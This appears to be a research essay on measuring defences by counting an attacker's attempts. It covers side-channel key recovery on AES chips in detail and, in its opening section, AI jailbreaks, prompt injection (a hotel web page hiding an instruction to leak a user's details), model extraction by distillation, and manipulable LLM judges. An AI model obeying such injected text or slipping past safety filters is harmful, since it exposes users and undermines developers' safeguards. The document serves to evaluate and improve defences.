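# Traces-to-Disclosure as a Measure of AI Defences: How Many Queries an Adaptive Attacker Needs

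## Side channels, safety filters and the idea of counting an attacker's queries

Traces-to-disclosure measures how well a cryptographic chip, such as the one in a bank card, protects its secret key. Engineers record the chip's power use while it encrypts and count how many of these recordings, called traces, a particular attack needs to recover the key. The higher the count, the longer an attacker has to spend with the chip. Companies that offer AI models to the public face a similar problem. They defend the models against people who want dangerous help or a copy of the model, and an attacker who fails once can try again. This raises the question of whether AI defences can also be measured by counting the queries an attacker needs to get past a filter or copy the model.

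### How power use reveals a key

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret number called the key. With a good cipher, nobody can feasibly work out the key from the messages alone. But the chip that runs the cipher draws current, and the amount depends on what the chip is doing. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a chip that may switch more transistors, and so use more power, when it adds two large numbers than when it adds one and zero. Engineers call an unintended source of information like this a side channel. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) had already warned that designers often assumed a closed and reliable computing environment, while real chips leak information.

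A trace is one recording of a device's physical behaviour, such as its power use, during one encryption. In the 2011 paper, the researchers used little more than a resistor and an oscilloscope to collect 4,000 traces from a smart card, each while the card encrypted a different random message with the same key. They sorted the traces by one bit of the result of the card's first table lookup and compared the readings at the moment the lookup finished. On a scale from 0 to 255, the average reading was 116.9 when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. Individual readings scatter by about 10 units around those averages, so a single trace cannot reveal the difference. With roughly 2,000 traces in each group, the gap between the averages is uncertain by only about a third of a unit, so the five-unit difference is clear.

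The attacker can use that bit to recover the key one byte at a time. The bit depends on one known byte of the message and one unknown byte of the key. For each of the 256 possible values of the key byte, the attacker works out what the bit would have been in every trace, sorts the traces into two groups by that bit and compares the groups' averages. A wrong guess sorts the traces more or less at random, so the gap between the averages shrinks towards zero, while the right guess leaves a clear gap. The key in this example has 16 bytes, so recovering it takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 comparisons, all on the same set of traces. Trying every possible key would take 2<sup>128</sup> attempts.

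A countermeasure is a change to the chip's design meant to make its traces reveal less about the key. Designers can even out the power use so that it varies less with the data, add electrical noise, or split each secret value into random parts. The first two methods never eliminate the leak, as Kocher and colleagues concede, but they make the attacker collect more traces. Cutting the strength of the signal relative to the noise by a factor of *k* multiplies the number of traces needed by *k*². A tenfold cut therefore requires a hundred times as many traces, unless the attacker can filter out the added noise.

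### Safety filters and the attacks on them

A large language model can produce text that would help someone do harm. A safety filter is any mechanism that blocks harmful requests or outputs. Developers build some of these mechanisms into the model by training it to refuse, and add others around it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tests added mechanisms at three points: an input guard checks the request, an input-modification step alters it before it reaches the model, and an output guard checks the reply. The user may see only a refusal, with no sign of which mechanism produced it.

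A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get past these defences. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs, where "direct" means that the attacker is the system's main user. In a prompt injection, somebody else attacks the user. Suppose a person asks an AI assistant to compare hotels, and one hotel's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the person's details to a stranger. The injection works if the assistant obeys that instruction. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where a jailbreak goes against the intent of the model's designer and a prompt injection against that of its user. NIST uses "prompt injection" more broadly, to include users who override a developer's instructions, but the narrower sense distinguishes attacks on the designer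 from attacks on the user.

In model extraction, the attacker instead uses a model's replies to reconstruct its parameters (the numbers set by training) or its behaviour. A common way to copy behaviour is distillation, in which the attacker trains a second model on the first one's replies. The weakest attacker in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) has a budget of 5,231 queries, where a query is one input to an AI system together with the reply it returns.

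Jailbreaks and model extraction both involve querying the model, so the attacker's queries are easy to count. Query counts suit prompt injection less well, because an attacker who plants text on a web page may never see what the assistant did with it. Tests usually address this by letting the attacker practise on the defended system first.

### How a judge decides that an attack succeeded

A tester who recovers a chip's key can confirm it by checking whether it decrypts the messages. There is no equally definite test for whether a safety filter has failed. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that "harmful" content has no formal definition, and that people without special expertise struggle to tell whether a set of dangerous instructions would work.

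Testers therefore rely on a judge, which takes a request and a reply and returns 1 for a successful attack or 0 for a failure. The judge can be a person or a simple search for certain words, but it is usually another language model applying written criteria. *DoubtProbe* (2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if its judge finds the final output harmful, so refusals and replies that steer the conversation somewhere safe don't count. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses a small safety model with a yes-or-no rubric as its judge. Three people checked a subset of the judge's verdicts and settled their disagreements by majority vote.

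These checks matter because judges make errors that don't average out. Rando and colleagues describe judges that count every reply short of a refusal as a success, even if it is useless to an attacker. They also note that a defence whose output filter resembles the judge will score almost perfectly, because the filter has already removed whatever the judge would have flagged. Judges can also be attacked. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 methods of manipulating judge models and found that judges remained susceptible, whether they were scoring single answers or comparing two. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that inconsistent judging can produce dramatically different results for the same jailbreak method in different papers.

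The usual way to report results is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted goals that an attack achieves within a stated number of queries. If a tester tries to obtain 200 forbidden things and the judge records success on 50, the rate is 25 percent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate counts goals met rather than attacks that worked. A goal met once in 392 tries can therefore count the same as one met on the first try.

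The number 392 comes from a real comparison. Huang and colleagues had reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89 percent of goals, against 31 percent for an older one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method had drawn 392 replies for each goal and kept the best, while the older method had a single reply to show for itself. If each try has a chance *p* of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is

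1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

For *p* = 0.01 and *N* = 392 this comes to 98 percent, so an attack that fails on nearly every try will almost always succeed at least once over that many tries. A success rate is nearly meaningless without its query budget, which is one reason to look at the number of queries directly.

The judge's errors affect the rate too. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each actually fail half the time, with a judge that is right on 80 percent of the replies from each. The judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly missed successes on the second, so the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent, and the second system wrongly appears safer.

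False alarms probably affect a query count even more than a rate, because the count stops at the first recorded success. If a filter never fails but the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a hundred, and those errors are independent, the judge will record its first false success at the hundredth query on average.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

A static attack is a fixed set of inputs prepared without regard to the defence under test, often by collecting prompts that worked on older models. Writers on AI security use "adaptive" for two different abilities, and *TriShieldRAG* (2026) remarks that the literature uses the term loosely.

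The first ability is learning from replies. In a guessing game where one player picks a number from 1 to 100 and answers each guess with "higher" or "lower", a player who uses the answers can find the number in at most seven guesses, while one who reads guesses from a list written beforehand may need a hundred. A reply-adaptive attacker likewise uses earlier replies to choose each query. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) models this as learning, in which the attacker starts with a belief about the system's weaknesses and updates it after every exchange.

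The second ability is building the whole attack around the particular defence. A burglar who learns that a house has alarms only on the ground floor will bring a ladder, and may get in on the first night without testing the doors. A design-adaptive attacker plans around a safety filter in the same way. Nasr and colleagues use "adaptive" in this sense, for attackers who explicitly change their strategy to counter a defence's design. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's models, similarly argues that non-adaptive tests give a useful baseline, but that a resourceful attacker who knows the defence will optimise against it.

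An attacker can know how a defence works without being able to learn from its responses, and the reverse is also possible. The attacker in *TriShieldRAG* knows how the defence works and sends no queries. The attack succeeds by leaving out a string of text, which a person could think of doing after reading the specification. The reverse case appears in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026), a theoretical work on systems that compress long lists of numbers with a matrix. The attacker sees the system's answers but never the matrix, and chooses each new input based on the previous inputs and answers. Many practical tests combine the two abilities. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows the defence's mechanism and decision rules and gets up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended system. If such an attacker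 does better than a static one, it is impossible to tell from that result alone which advantage was responsible.

In the chip example above, the attacker collected 4,000 traces from randomly chosen messages and analysed them afterwards, so no measurement depended on an earlier one. The attack required skill in understanding the cipher and choosing which bit to examine. Attacks on AI systems frequently rely more on trial and error, with earlier responses guiding later queries.

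### From traces to queries

Tests of AI defences have parts that match those of side-channel tests. A query corresponds to a trace, and a safety filter corresponds to a countermeasure. The judge's first recorded success, or a sufficiently good copy of the model, corresponds to the disclosed key. A filter can therefore be measured by queries-to-success, the number of queries a stated attack makes before a stated judge records the first success.

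The side-channel analogy is weaker for jailbreaks than for model extraction. Each trace from a chip carries a little information about the same fixed key, so the information accumulates at a rate engineers can predict. A refused jailbreak may teach the attacker nothing, in which case further queries only give the attacker more chances to get lucky. Model extraction looks more like the chip case because each reply can reveal more about one fixed set of parameters.

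A search of preprints for the metric by name found no work on AI defences that uses it, but several recent papers measure nearly the same thing. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in spirit. It gives the example of two models, one that complies with a harmful request at once and another that complies only on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten queries, both have an attack success rate of 100 percent. Classical security would distinguish them by work factor, the effort an adversary needs to break a system, and the paper proposes something similar for language models. It measures computation rather than queries because a single step of one attack can require far more computation than a step of another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures the expected number of dollars an attacker spends before finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that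 works on at least a set fraction of the requests in a given area of harm.

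## What traces-to-disclosure measures on a cryptographic chip

The smart-card researchers in the previous section collected 4,000 traces, but they might have found the key with fewer. To learn how many an attack needs, a tester runs the analysis on the first hundred traces, then the first two hundred, and so on until the correct key ranks first. *Prototype IC with WDDL and Differential Routing* (Tiri, Hwang and colleagues, 2005) defines traces-to-disclosure, which it calls measurements to disclosure, as the number of traces at which the correlation for the correct key overtakes the highest correlation for any wrong key.

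### How the right guess takes the lead

A correlation coefficient is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. In a correlation attack, the two lists are the measurements and the attacker's predictions of them.

The processors that Tiri and colleagues attacked run AES, a standard cipher, with a 16-byte key. At the end of each encryption, a register in the processor replaces its previous contents with the finished, scrambled message. Every bit that changes draws a little current, so the supply current should peak higher when more bits change. The attacker knows the scrambled message. By guessing one byte of the key, the attacker can also work backwards to eight of the bits that the register held before, and count how many of them changed. (Strictly, the guess is at a byte of the cipher's last "round key", from which the original key follows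 easily.)

The attacker repeats this for every trace and each of the 256 possible values of the key byte, so each guess has its own list of predicted counts between 0 and 8. The attacker then computes the correlation between each list and the current peaks, and ranks the guesses by the result. Suppose the right guess predicts one, seven and four changed bits in three encryptions. On a noiseless chip, the second peak would be the highest, the third would fall halfway between the other two, and the correlation would be 1. On a real chip, noise may reduce the right guess's correlation to less than 0.1.

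With few traces, a correlation that weak disappears among the wrong guesses. If the wrong guesses behave like pure chance, each one's correlation after *N* traces typically strays from zero by about 1/√*N*, and the largest of the 255 reaches about 2.8/√*N*. After 100 traces that is 0.28, far above a right guess whose true correlation is 0.06. After 10,000 traces it has shrunk to 0.028, and the right guess stands clear. The two meet when 2.8/√*N* equals the true correlation ρ, so the number of traces needed is roughly

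*N* ≈ 8/ρ².

For ρ = 0.06, this comes to about 2,200 traces. Halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces needed, as does halving the signal relative to the noise.

A wrong guess's correlation is not always due to chance. Zhang, Vega and Taylor (2016), in *Power Side Channels in Security ICs*, describe "ghost peaks", which arise when several guesses correlate with the bit under attack. The correct guess can also lead by luck, which happens one time in 256 after only a few traces. A sensible tester therefore waits until the lead lasts, although the 2005 definition mentions only the crossing. The tester also has to know the key beforehand to see which of the 256 lines is the correct one, whereas a real attacker sees only that some guess is leading.

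### Two processors on one chip

Tiri and colleagues built two versions of the same AES processor on one chip. The unprotected version uses ordinary logic, in which a gate draws current from the supply only when its output rises from 0 to 1, so the current depends on the data. The protected version uses wave dynamic differential logic (WDDL), which gives every gate two outputs with opposite values. Both outputs go to 0 at the start of each clock cycle, and then exactly one of them rises, whatever the data. This keeps the power use constant only if both output wires take the same charge, so the designers ran each pair of wires side by side over the same length. The protection triples the processor's area and roughly quadruples its power use.

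The researchers then ran the same attack on both, with up to 15,000 traces from the unprotected processor and 1.5 million from the protected one.

| | Unprotected | Protected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest key byte | 320 | 21,185 | 66 |
| Mean of the bytes found | 2,133 | 255,391 | 120 |
| Hardest byte found | 8,168 | 1,276,186 | 156 |
| Bytes not found | none | 5 of 16 | |
| Whole key | 8,168 | more than 1,500,000 | more than 180 |

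The attack tests all sixteen bytes of the key on the same traces, so it has the whole key once it recovers the hardest byte. That took 8,168 traces on the unprotected processor. On the protected one, five bytes were still hidden when the measuring stopped. Statisticians call such a result censored, because only a lower limit on the count is known.

The protected mean of 255,391 leaves out those five bytes and averages only the eleven that the attack recovered, so it understates how many traces the attack would need. Even if the attack had recovered all five immediately after the last trace, the mean for the sixteen bytes would have been about 644,000, or some 300 times the unprotected mean.

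Leaving out censored bytes can even make a better chip look worse. If the designers had improved the wiring around the hardest byte recovered, so that it also stayed hidden through all 1.5 million traces, the mean of the remaining ten bytes would be about 153,000, and the chip would appear 40 percent less resistant. A median would avoid this problem as long as more than half of the bytes were recovered, because it depends only on the counts in the middle.

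The ratio for the whole key is a fairer comparison than the ratio of the means, because it covers all sixteen bytes on both processors. But the figure of "more than 180" depends partly on how many traces the testers collected. If they had stopped at 1.3 million, the ratio for the same chip would have been "more than 159".

### The claim of practical immunity

Tiri and colleagues wrote that they believed this was the first chip practically immune to differential power analysis. They called the attack "de facto infeasible" because most practical systems would stop using a key before an attacker could collect that many traces.

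Their own equipment could take up to 400 measurements a second. At that speed, 1.5 million traces take a little over an hour. The claim therefore depends less on how hard the measurements are than on how many times the device encrypts with one key before changing it. *Quantum-enabled framework for the Advanced Encryption Standard in the post-quantum era* (2025) simulates an attack on one AES key byte at several noise levels and treats traces-to-disclosure as a limit that the attacker would stay below if the system changed its key often enough. All the traces have to come from the same key, because a new key makes the attacker start again. The paper cautions that the number of traces an attacker can get from a given number of encryptions depends on the deployment.

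Later work found weaknesses in the logic style. *Successful Attack on an FPGA-based WDDL DES Cryptoprocessor* reports the recovery of a full key from a WDDL-protected processor, after preparing the traces with a method that exploits the countermeasure's characteristics. That processor ran DES, an older cipher, on an FPGA, a chip whose circuit the user configures after manufacture. Its builders had not constrained where the wires ran, whereas the 2005 design depended on matched wires. *Shall we trust WDDL?* reports that the two outputs of a gate may switch at slightly different times, so the timing of the current can reveal data even if the total charge does not. The researchers characterised this timing difference in simulation and observed the weakness on an FPGA.

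Neither of these papers attacked the 2005 chip, so its count still holds for the attack that Tiri and colleagues used. But a claim of immunity also covers attacks they did not try, and the two later papers make that claim hard to accept for the logic style in general.

### Success rates and guessing entropy

If a tester repeats an attack with fresh traces, the noise will be different and the crossing point will move. A single count therefore doesn't show how likely an attacker is to succeed with, say, half as many traces. Standaert, Malkin and Yung, in *A Unified Framework for the Analysis of Side-Channel Key Recovery Attacks*, proposed two measures of how well an attack does with a fixed number of traces.

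The success rate and the guessing entropy both start from a ranked list of guesses, with the most likely first. The success rate of order *o* is the probability that the correct value is among the first *o* guesses. The ordinary success rate is of order 1, the probability that the correct value is ranked first. The guessing entropy is the average position of the correct value, which is also the average number of guesses the attacker has to test. The definitions also limit the attacker's computing time and memory, because a success rate means little if no real computer could run the attack.

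Suppose a tester runs an attack ten times, with 1,000 fresh traces each time. The correct key byte ranks first in six runs, second in two, fifth in one and fortieth in one. The success rate is 60 percent at order 1 and 80 percent at order 2. The guessing entropy is 5.5, mostly because of the run in which the correct byte ranked fortieth. An attacker who can test a few guesses would care more about the 80 percent.

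An attack that usually finds a single byte can also fail to find the whole key most of the time. If it finds each byte independently with probability 90 percent, it will find all sixteen only 0.9<sup>16</sup> ≈ 19 percent of the time. To find the whole key 90 percent of the time, it has to find each byte more than 99 percent of the time.

### Searching the remaining keys

An attacker can find the key once the traces narrow it down to a manageable number of candidates, because a computer can then try each one on a known message. Standaert and colleagues point out that a short list of candidates from a few traces may threaten a system more than the exact key from many.

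An attacker with eleven of the protected processor's sixteen key bytes correct has five left to find, which leaves 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would need about 18 minutes. The attacker would not know for certain which five bytes were wrong, and trying every choice of five out of sixteen multiplies the work by 4,368. That would take the same computer about 56 days, or much less if the weak correlations showed which bytes were doubtful. The processor did not disclose its key by the 2005 definition, but it had probably leaked enough for a determined attacker to find it.

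In practice the attacker can also use the ranking of the uncertain bytes to try the most likely combinations first. Martin, Mather and colleagues, in *Characterisation and Estimation of the Key Rank Distribution*, describe how testers measure the remaining work. Testers score each complete key by adding the scores of its sixteen bytes, and define the key rank as the number of keys that score higher than the correct one. A rank of zero means the correct key is at the top. Testers who know the key can estimate its rank to within a factor of two without carrying out the search, so they can assess searches too large for their own computers.

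They can't extrapolate this figure from one byte, because different attacks can produce the same distribution of ranks for individual bytes but different distributions for the whole key. The rank also varies enormously between repetitions of the same attack. Martin and colleagues used a more precise algorithm to test whether imprecise estimation caused this spread. The spread remained, and its pattern did not depend on the statistical test or on how noisy the traces were. The variation was greatest among ranks that an attacker might just be able to search, which is where it matters most.

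Averages can mislead when the spread is this wide. If one run leaves 2<sup>20</sup> keys to try and another leaves 2<sup>60</sup>, the average is about 2<sup>59</sup>, which looks reassuring even though an attacker would find the first key instantly. Averaging the exponents gives 40, which is more representative but still hides the easy case. Martin and colleagues recommend percentiles, which let a manufacturer ask how much searching would break, for example, the weakest 5 percent of cases.

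### What a trace costs

Because an attacker can trade traces for computing time, it helps to express both in the same unit. Cryptographers usually measure effort in bits, where *n* bits means 2<sup>*n*</sup> operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. If each trace counts as one operation, the 15,000 traces from the unprotected processor come to about 14 bits (log₂ 15,000 ≈ 13.9) and the 1.5 million from the protected one come to 20.5 bits, compared with 128 bits for trying every possible key.

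The plain conversion counts taking a trace and trying a key as equal work, but taking a trace is much slower, so a fairer conversion adds bits for it. If a trace takes as long as about a thousand key trials, this adds 10 bits, and 15,000 traces come to 24 bits. If it takes as long as a billion trials, this adds 30 bits, and the total is 44. The equipment used in 2005 took 400 traces a second, so one trace took as long as 2.5 million trials on a computer that tries a billion keys a second, which adds about 21 bits.

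The right addition depends largely on the device, because an attacker collects traces far more slowly from a contactless card that encrypts once per payment than from a processor on a laboratory bench. Collecting traces is also harder to do in parallel than searching. An attacker can rent a thousand computers to search faster, but a thousand cards with different keys do not help to collect traces from one of them.

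### One attack, one set-up, one definition

An attack can fail because the device is strong or because the attacker is weak, and the trace count alone doesn't show which. Standaert and colleagues made this problem the starting point of their framework. In *Holistic Power Side-Channel Leakage Assessment*, Althoff, Blackstone and Kastner make the same objection to traces-to-disclosure, arguing that the metric is "fundamentally tied to the employed attack method(s)" and that attacks keep getting better and cheaper.

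*One for all* compared the most popular statistical tests, including the difference of averages from the previous section and the correlation used here. The tests are essentially equivalent when they start from the same assumptions about how the device leaks, so switching between them barely affects the count. Better assumptions or using more of the trace can make a large difference. Althoff and colleagues constructed an example in which measurements from one moment identify which of two keys is in use 64 percent of the time. The two keys look nearly alike at a second moment, so a tester might ignore it, but using both moments together raises the figure to 91 percent.

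An attacker who can practise on an identical device may need only one or two traces from the target. Zhang and colleagues describe such "template" attacks, in which the attacker builds a detailed model of the practice device's power use and then applies it to the target. Researchers have broken a DES implementation this way with a single trace. A count of traces from the target leaves out the measurements taken on the practice device, which may number in the thousands. The attacker's knowledge of a countermeasure can change the count in a similar way.

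The number of traces needed also depends on the test set-up. In the 2005 test, a signal from the chip marked the start of each encryption, and only the AES processor was working during the attack. Tiri and colleagues note that without the start signal it would be almost impossible to tell when the protected processor was encrypting, and that ordinary circuits running beside it would make the measurements less accurate. The same attack would probably need more traces in the field, though better probes or filtering would reduce the number.

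Two testers can get different counts from the same traces if they define recovery differently, for example as finding one byte or the whole key, or as the correct guess first taking the lead or keeping it. Althoff and colleagues expand MTD as "mean traces to disclosure", which suggests an average, while the 2005 definition gives one crossing point for each byte. For some bytes on the protected processor, the correct guess had a strong negative correlation because the wire carrying the opposite value took more charge than its partner. A tester who looked only for the highest positive correlation would have missed those bytes and overstated the chip's resistance.

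### Certification with a fixed number of traces

Laboratories that certify products cannot try every attack, and many don't try to recover the key at all. The first edition of the international standard for this kind of testing, ISO/IEC 17825 (ISO/IEC, 2016), set thresholds of 10,000 traces for security level 3 and 100,000 for level 4, the two highest levels in the related standard for cryptographic modules. According to *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* (2019), that edition's only measure of vulnerability to differential attacks on symmetric ciphers such as AES was Test Vector Leakage Assessment, a leakage-detection method.

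In its usual form, the tester records one group of traces while the chip encrypts the same message repeatedly and another while it encrypts random messages. At each moment in the traces, the tester divides the gap between the two averages by the uncertainty in that gap. Althoff and colleagues give the formula as

*t* = (x̄₀ − x̄₁) / √(*s*₀²/*N*₀ + *s*₁²/*N*₁),

where x̄ is a group's average, *s* its scatter and *N* its number of traces. If *t* is beyond about 4.5 in either direction, the chip fails, because chance alone would produce such a value less than once in 100,000 comparisons. (A trace with more than 100,000 points will therefore tend to produce a false alarm somewhere unless the tester corrects for the number of comparisons.)

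The uncertainty shrinks as traces accumulate, so any real gap eventually crosses the threshold. With two equal groups, 10,000 traces in total are typically enough to detect a gap of 9 percent of the scatter, and 100,000 are enough to detect one of about 3 percent. A pass means the tester found no leak of that size within the budget. It is a censored result, like the five missing bytes, because a larger budget might have produced a failure.

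A trace threshold in such a test is also different from traces-to-disclosure. A leak can be detectable long before it reveals a key, and some detectable leaks may never reveal one. The easiest key byte on the protected processor took 21,185 traces to recover, which is more than the level 3 threshold, but the processor might still have failed at level 3. A pass doesn't rule out an attack either, because the test examines one moment at a time. In real traces from an AES circuit, Althoff and colleagues found pairs of moments that the test rated secure, even in its extended version for combined moments. A classifier that used both moments together still distinguished two keys more than 70 percent of the time.

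A second edition replaced the 2016 standard in January 2024 and moved the pass/fail figures to an annex, so the older thresholds should be checked against that annex before being treated as current. ISO/IEC (2024) says the new edition's method can provide low to medium assurance. It cannot provide high assurance because it treats the chip as a closed box and ignores the particular implementation and its countermeasures. ISO/IEC also aims to keep costs moderate, because assurance rises little after a certain number of traces. It warns that attackers with more resources may still exploit a product that has passed, and that more sophisticated attacks can succeed. Even so, *The Price of Peeking* (2026) reports that tests of this kind dominate evaluation practice.

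## How knowledge of the countermeasure changes the count

Testers who treat a chip as a closed box don't use knowledge of how it protects itself, but a real attacker might. The design may leak, or someone may work it out from a chip they bought. An attacker who understands a countermeasure can need far fewer traces than one who doesn't.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long accepted Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. One reason is that keys are easier to replace than designs. If one customer's key leaks, a bank can issue a new card, but if the security of ten million cards depends on a secret design, a single leak affects them all.

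Designers of modern ciphers follow the principle by publishing their ciphers, which outsiders then spend years trying to break. In *Worst-case side-channel security*, Bronchain (2022) argues that chip evaluators should follow the principle too, by studying the full design and treating even the way the chip leaks as public knowledge.

The argument is mostly that attacks improve after a product goes on sale. The evaluator states at launch that no attack will succeed with fewer than some number of traces, but attackers then have years to develop better methods, as they have recently done with deep learning. The number of traces needed will therefore probably fall. Bronchain wants evaluators to estimate how low it will eventually go, and giving them every advantage is a quick way to do that. Bronchain compared attackers who first practised on an identical device. With unlimited practice, those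 who could see the chip's internal random numbers while practising did no better than those who couldn't, but they needed much less practice to reach that level.

The result is still an estimate, because another laboratory may have a better probe or statistical model. This is why Bronchain often calls such evaluations "close to" worst-case.

### Working backwards from the strongest attacker

Testers often begin with a simple attack and improve it until they run out of time or money. Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues, in *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, instead recommend starting with the strongest attacker, a method they call backwards evaluation. They point out that people disagree about what a "practical" attacker can do, and that the answer changes over time. It is easier to agree on what the strongest attacker would have.

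Their worst-case attacker has the source code or the circuit description. The attacker can practise almost without limit on a device where they choose the messages and keys, see the random numbers that the countermeasures use, and switch countermeasures off if the chip allows it. The attacker then moves to traces with an unknown key, and the evaluator counts how many traces the attacker needs to find that key.

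The evaluator then removes the advantages one at a time and records how much harder the attack becomes. Suppose an attacker with every advantage needs 1,000 traces to recover a chip's key, one who can't choose the messages needs 1,500, and one who also lacks the source code needs 40,000. Most of the chip's apparent strength then comes from the secrecy of the code, and the count would fall to about 1,500 if the code leaked.

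Some of these advantages may look unrealistic. In *Not so Difficult in the End*, Wu, Perin and Picek object that even laboratories with all the design documents would rarely see a chip's random numbers, because nobody can read the registers that hold them from outside. For software, Azouaoui and colleagues give the reasonable answer that a developer can make the program output its random numbers during the evaluation, which barely changes how the rest of the program leaks, and remove that feature before the product goes on sale.

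How much knowing the design helps an attacker depends on the chip. Azouaoui and colleagues describe an attack on an unprotected program for elliptic-curve cryptography, another way of using secret keys. With the full code, the attacker could predict about 1,600 intermediate values and look for them all in a single trace. An attacker who knew only which multiplication method the program used could still exploit roughly 46 percent of the leakage, and could guess at the rest by trying the methods found in public software. Keeping this program secret would therefore have slowed an attacker down but given little lasting protection. The results were very different for a program with countermeasures.

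### ANSSI's protected AES

In 2019 the French security agency ANSSI published a program that runs the AES cipher on the ARM Cortex-M4, a small processor found in connected household devices. ANSSI intended it for research and did not claim it was ready for certification or commercial use. The program combines two countermeasures, masking and shuffling.

Masking means that the chip never handles a secret byte *x* directly. It works with a disguised value,

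*C* = (*r* ⊗ *x*) ⊕ *a*,

where *r* and *a* are random numbers, called masks, that the chip draws afresh for each encryption. The symbol ⊗ stands for a special kind of multiplication that turns two bytes into another byte, and ⊕ flips the bits of one byte wherever the other has a 1. The disguised value alone reveals almost nothing about *x*, so an attacker has to combine what the trace reveals about *C* with what it reveals about the masks. Each of these readings is noisy, and combining them multiplies the noise.

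Shuffling means the chip processes the bytes in a random order, so a reading taken at a particular moment could belong to any of them. Sixteen bytes have about 2<sup>44</sup> possible orders, far too many to try for every trace.

ANSSI's preliminary leakage assessment found no sign, even with 100,000 traces, that the traces depended on the secret data. But in *Side-Channel Countermeasures’ Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations*, Bronchain and Standaert (2020) recovered the full key with fewer than 2,000.

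They did so by studying the published code and dealing with each countermeasure separately, an approach they call dissection. From the code, they learned that the chip prepares a table before each encryption using only the mask *r*. This step leaks so strongly that they could identify *r* from a single trace, and they did so correctly for all 200,000 traces they tried, which left only the mask *a*.

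The code also showed that the shuffling was weak in a step that comes after the table lookups. This step mixes the bytes in groups of four and has only four possible orders, and Bronchain and Standaert could tell which one the chip had used 98 percent of the time. Someone who had not read the code would naturally attack the table lookups instead, which the chip shuffles thoroughly.

The equipment cost a few thousand euros and collected about 35 traces a second, so 2,000 traces took around a minute. Practice required another 500,000 traces with known keys and masks, which took about four hours to collect and are not included in the count of 2,000.

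### Why 100,000 and 2,000 are not comparable counts

The figure of 100,000 comes from a detection test and the figure of 2,000 from an attack, so they do not measure the same thing. The first is the number of traces at which testing stopped, not the number at which anyone recovered a key.

Azouaoui and colleagues describe the preliminary assessment as an attack on a single target and conclude that the two figures differ by a factor of more than 50. The comparison is partly justified because ANSSI's assessment did include some basic attacks, but it does not establish that knowing the design made the key 50 times easier to find.

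The two teams also used different chips. Bronchain and Standaert ran the program on another manufacturer's version of the same processor, with their own probe. When they told ANSSI about the results, the agency shared the traces from its own assessment. The same attack recovered the key from about 5,000 of those traces and a search of 2<sup>32</sup> remaining keys. Bronchain and Standaert attributed the difference mostly to their own better measurements. This replication makes the case much more convincing because it rules out the possibility that the attack worked only on their chip. It also shows that traces from the set-up that had passed the detection test were enough to reveal the key.

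### Five attackers who know the design

Bronchain and Standaert compared five versions of their attack. In the last column, the attacker can search the 2<sup>32</sup> most likely keys, which would take about four seconds on a computer that tries a billion keys a second.

| Attacker | What the attacker does | Traces without a key search | Traces with a key search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Reads the disguised data at a step the chip does not shuffle | 10,000 | 3,000 |
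| A2 | Reads data and mask at the four-order step, ignoring clues to the order | more than 50,000 | 20,000 |
| A3 | Does the same, but weighs the four orders by how likely they are | 3,000 | 1,100 |
| A4 | Does the same, but considers only the likeliest order | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| A5 | Uses a small neural network to read the data and the mask | 2,000 | 900 |

The difference between A2 and A3 shows how much the shuffling protects the key when the attacker can't undo it. With four possible orders, each reading carries about a quarter of the information. The attacker has to combine two readings, one of the masked data and one of the mask, so the number of traces should rise by a factor of about 4 × 4 = 16. The measured counts of 20,000 and 1,100 differ by a factor of about 18, close to this estimate.

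A1 reads the data at an unshuffled step, but it needs more traces than A3 because the chip handles four bytes at once at that step, and the three bytes A1 is not targeting act as noise. Designers could easily block A1 by shuffling that step too. This would not raise the chip's worst-case count, because A5 would still need only 900 traces.

All five attackers in the table know the design and recover the mask *r* from a single trace. The table therefore compares ways of using design knowledge and does not include an attacker who lacks it.

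Bronchain and Standaert attribute the low counts mainly to the processor, not to ANSSI's programmers. Masking works by amplifying noise, and the processor produces little of it. At the noise level they measured, they estimate that a program would have to split each secret value into 18 parts to withstand attacks with up to 2<sup>64</sup> traces. That would make the program much slower.

### The same kind of network without the design knowledge

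The researchers also tried attacks that made much less use of the design. They gave a neural network the same useful moments from the traces but had it learn how to combine them. They call this test "close to black box" rather than fully black box because they used their knowledge of the program to choose those moments. None of these attacks succeeded.

Simulations suggested why. When the simulated chip used only the ⊕ mask, the network did as well as a conventional attack, without ever seeing the masks. Adding the ⊗ mask made the attack harder, even though the researchers gave the network the value of *r*. With 4-bit numbers, it needed five times as many traces as before. With 8-bit numbers, the size AES uses, it could not recover the secret even with a hundred times as many. The network had failed to learn the multiplication, which a person who has read the design can write in one line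 of code.

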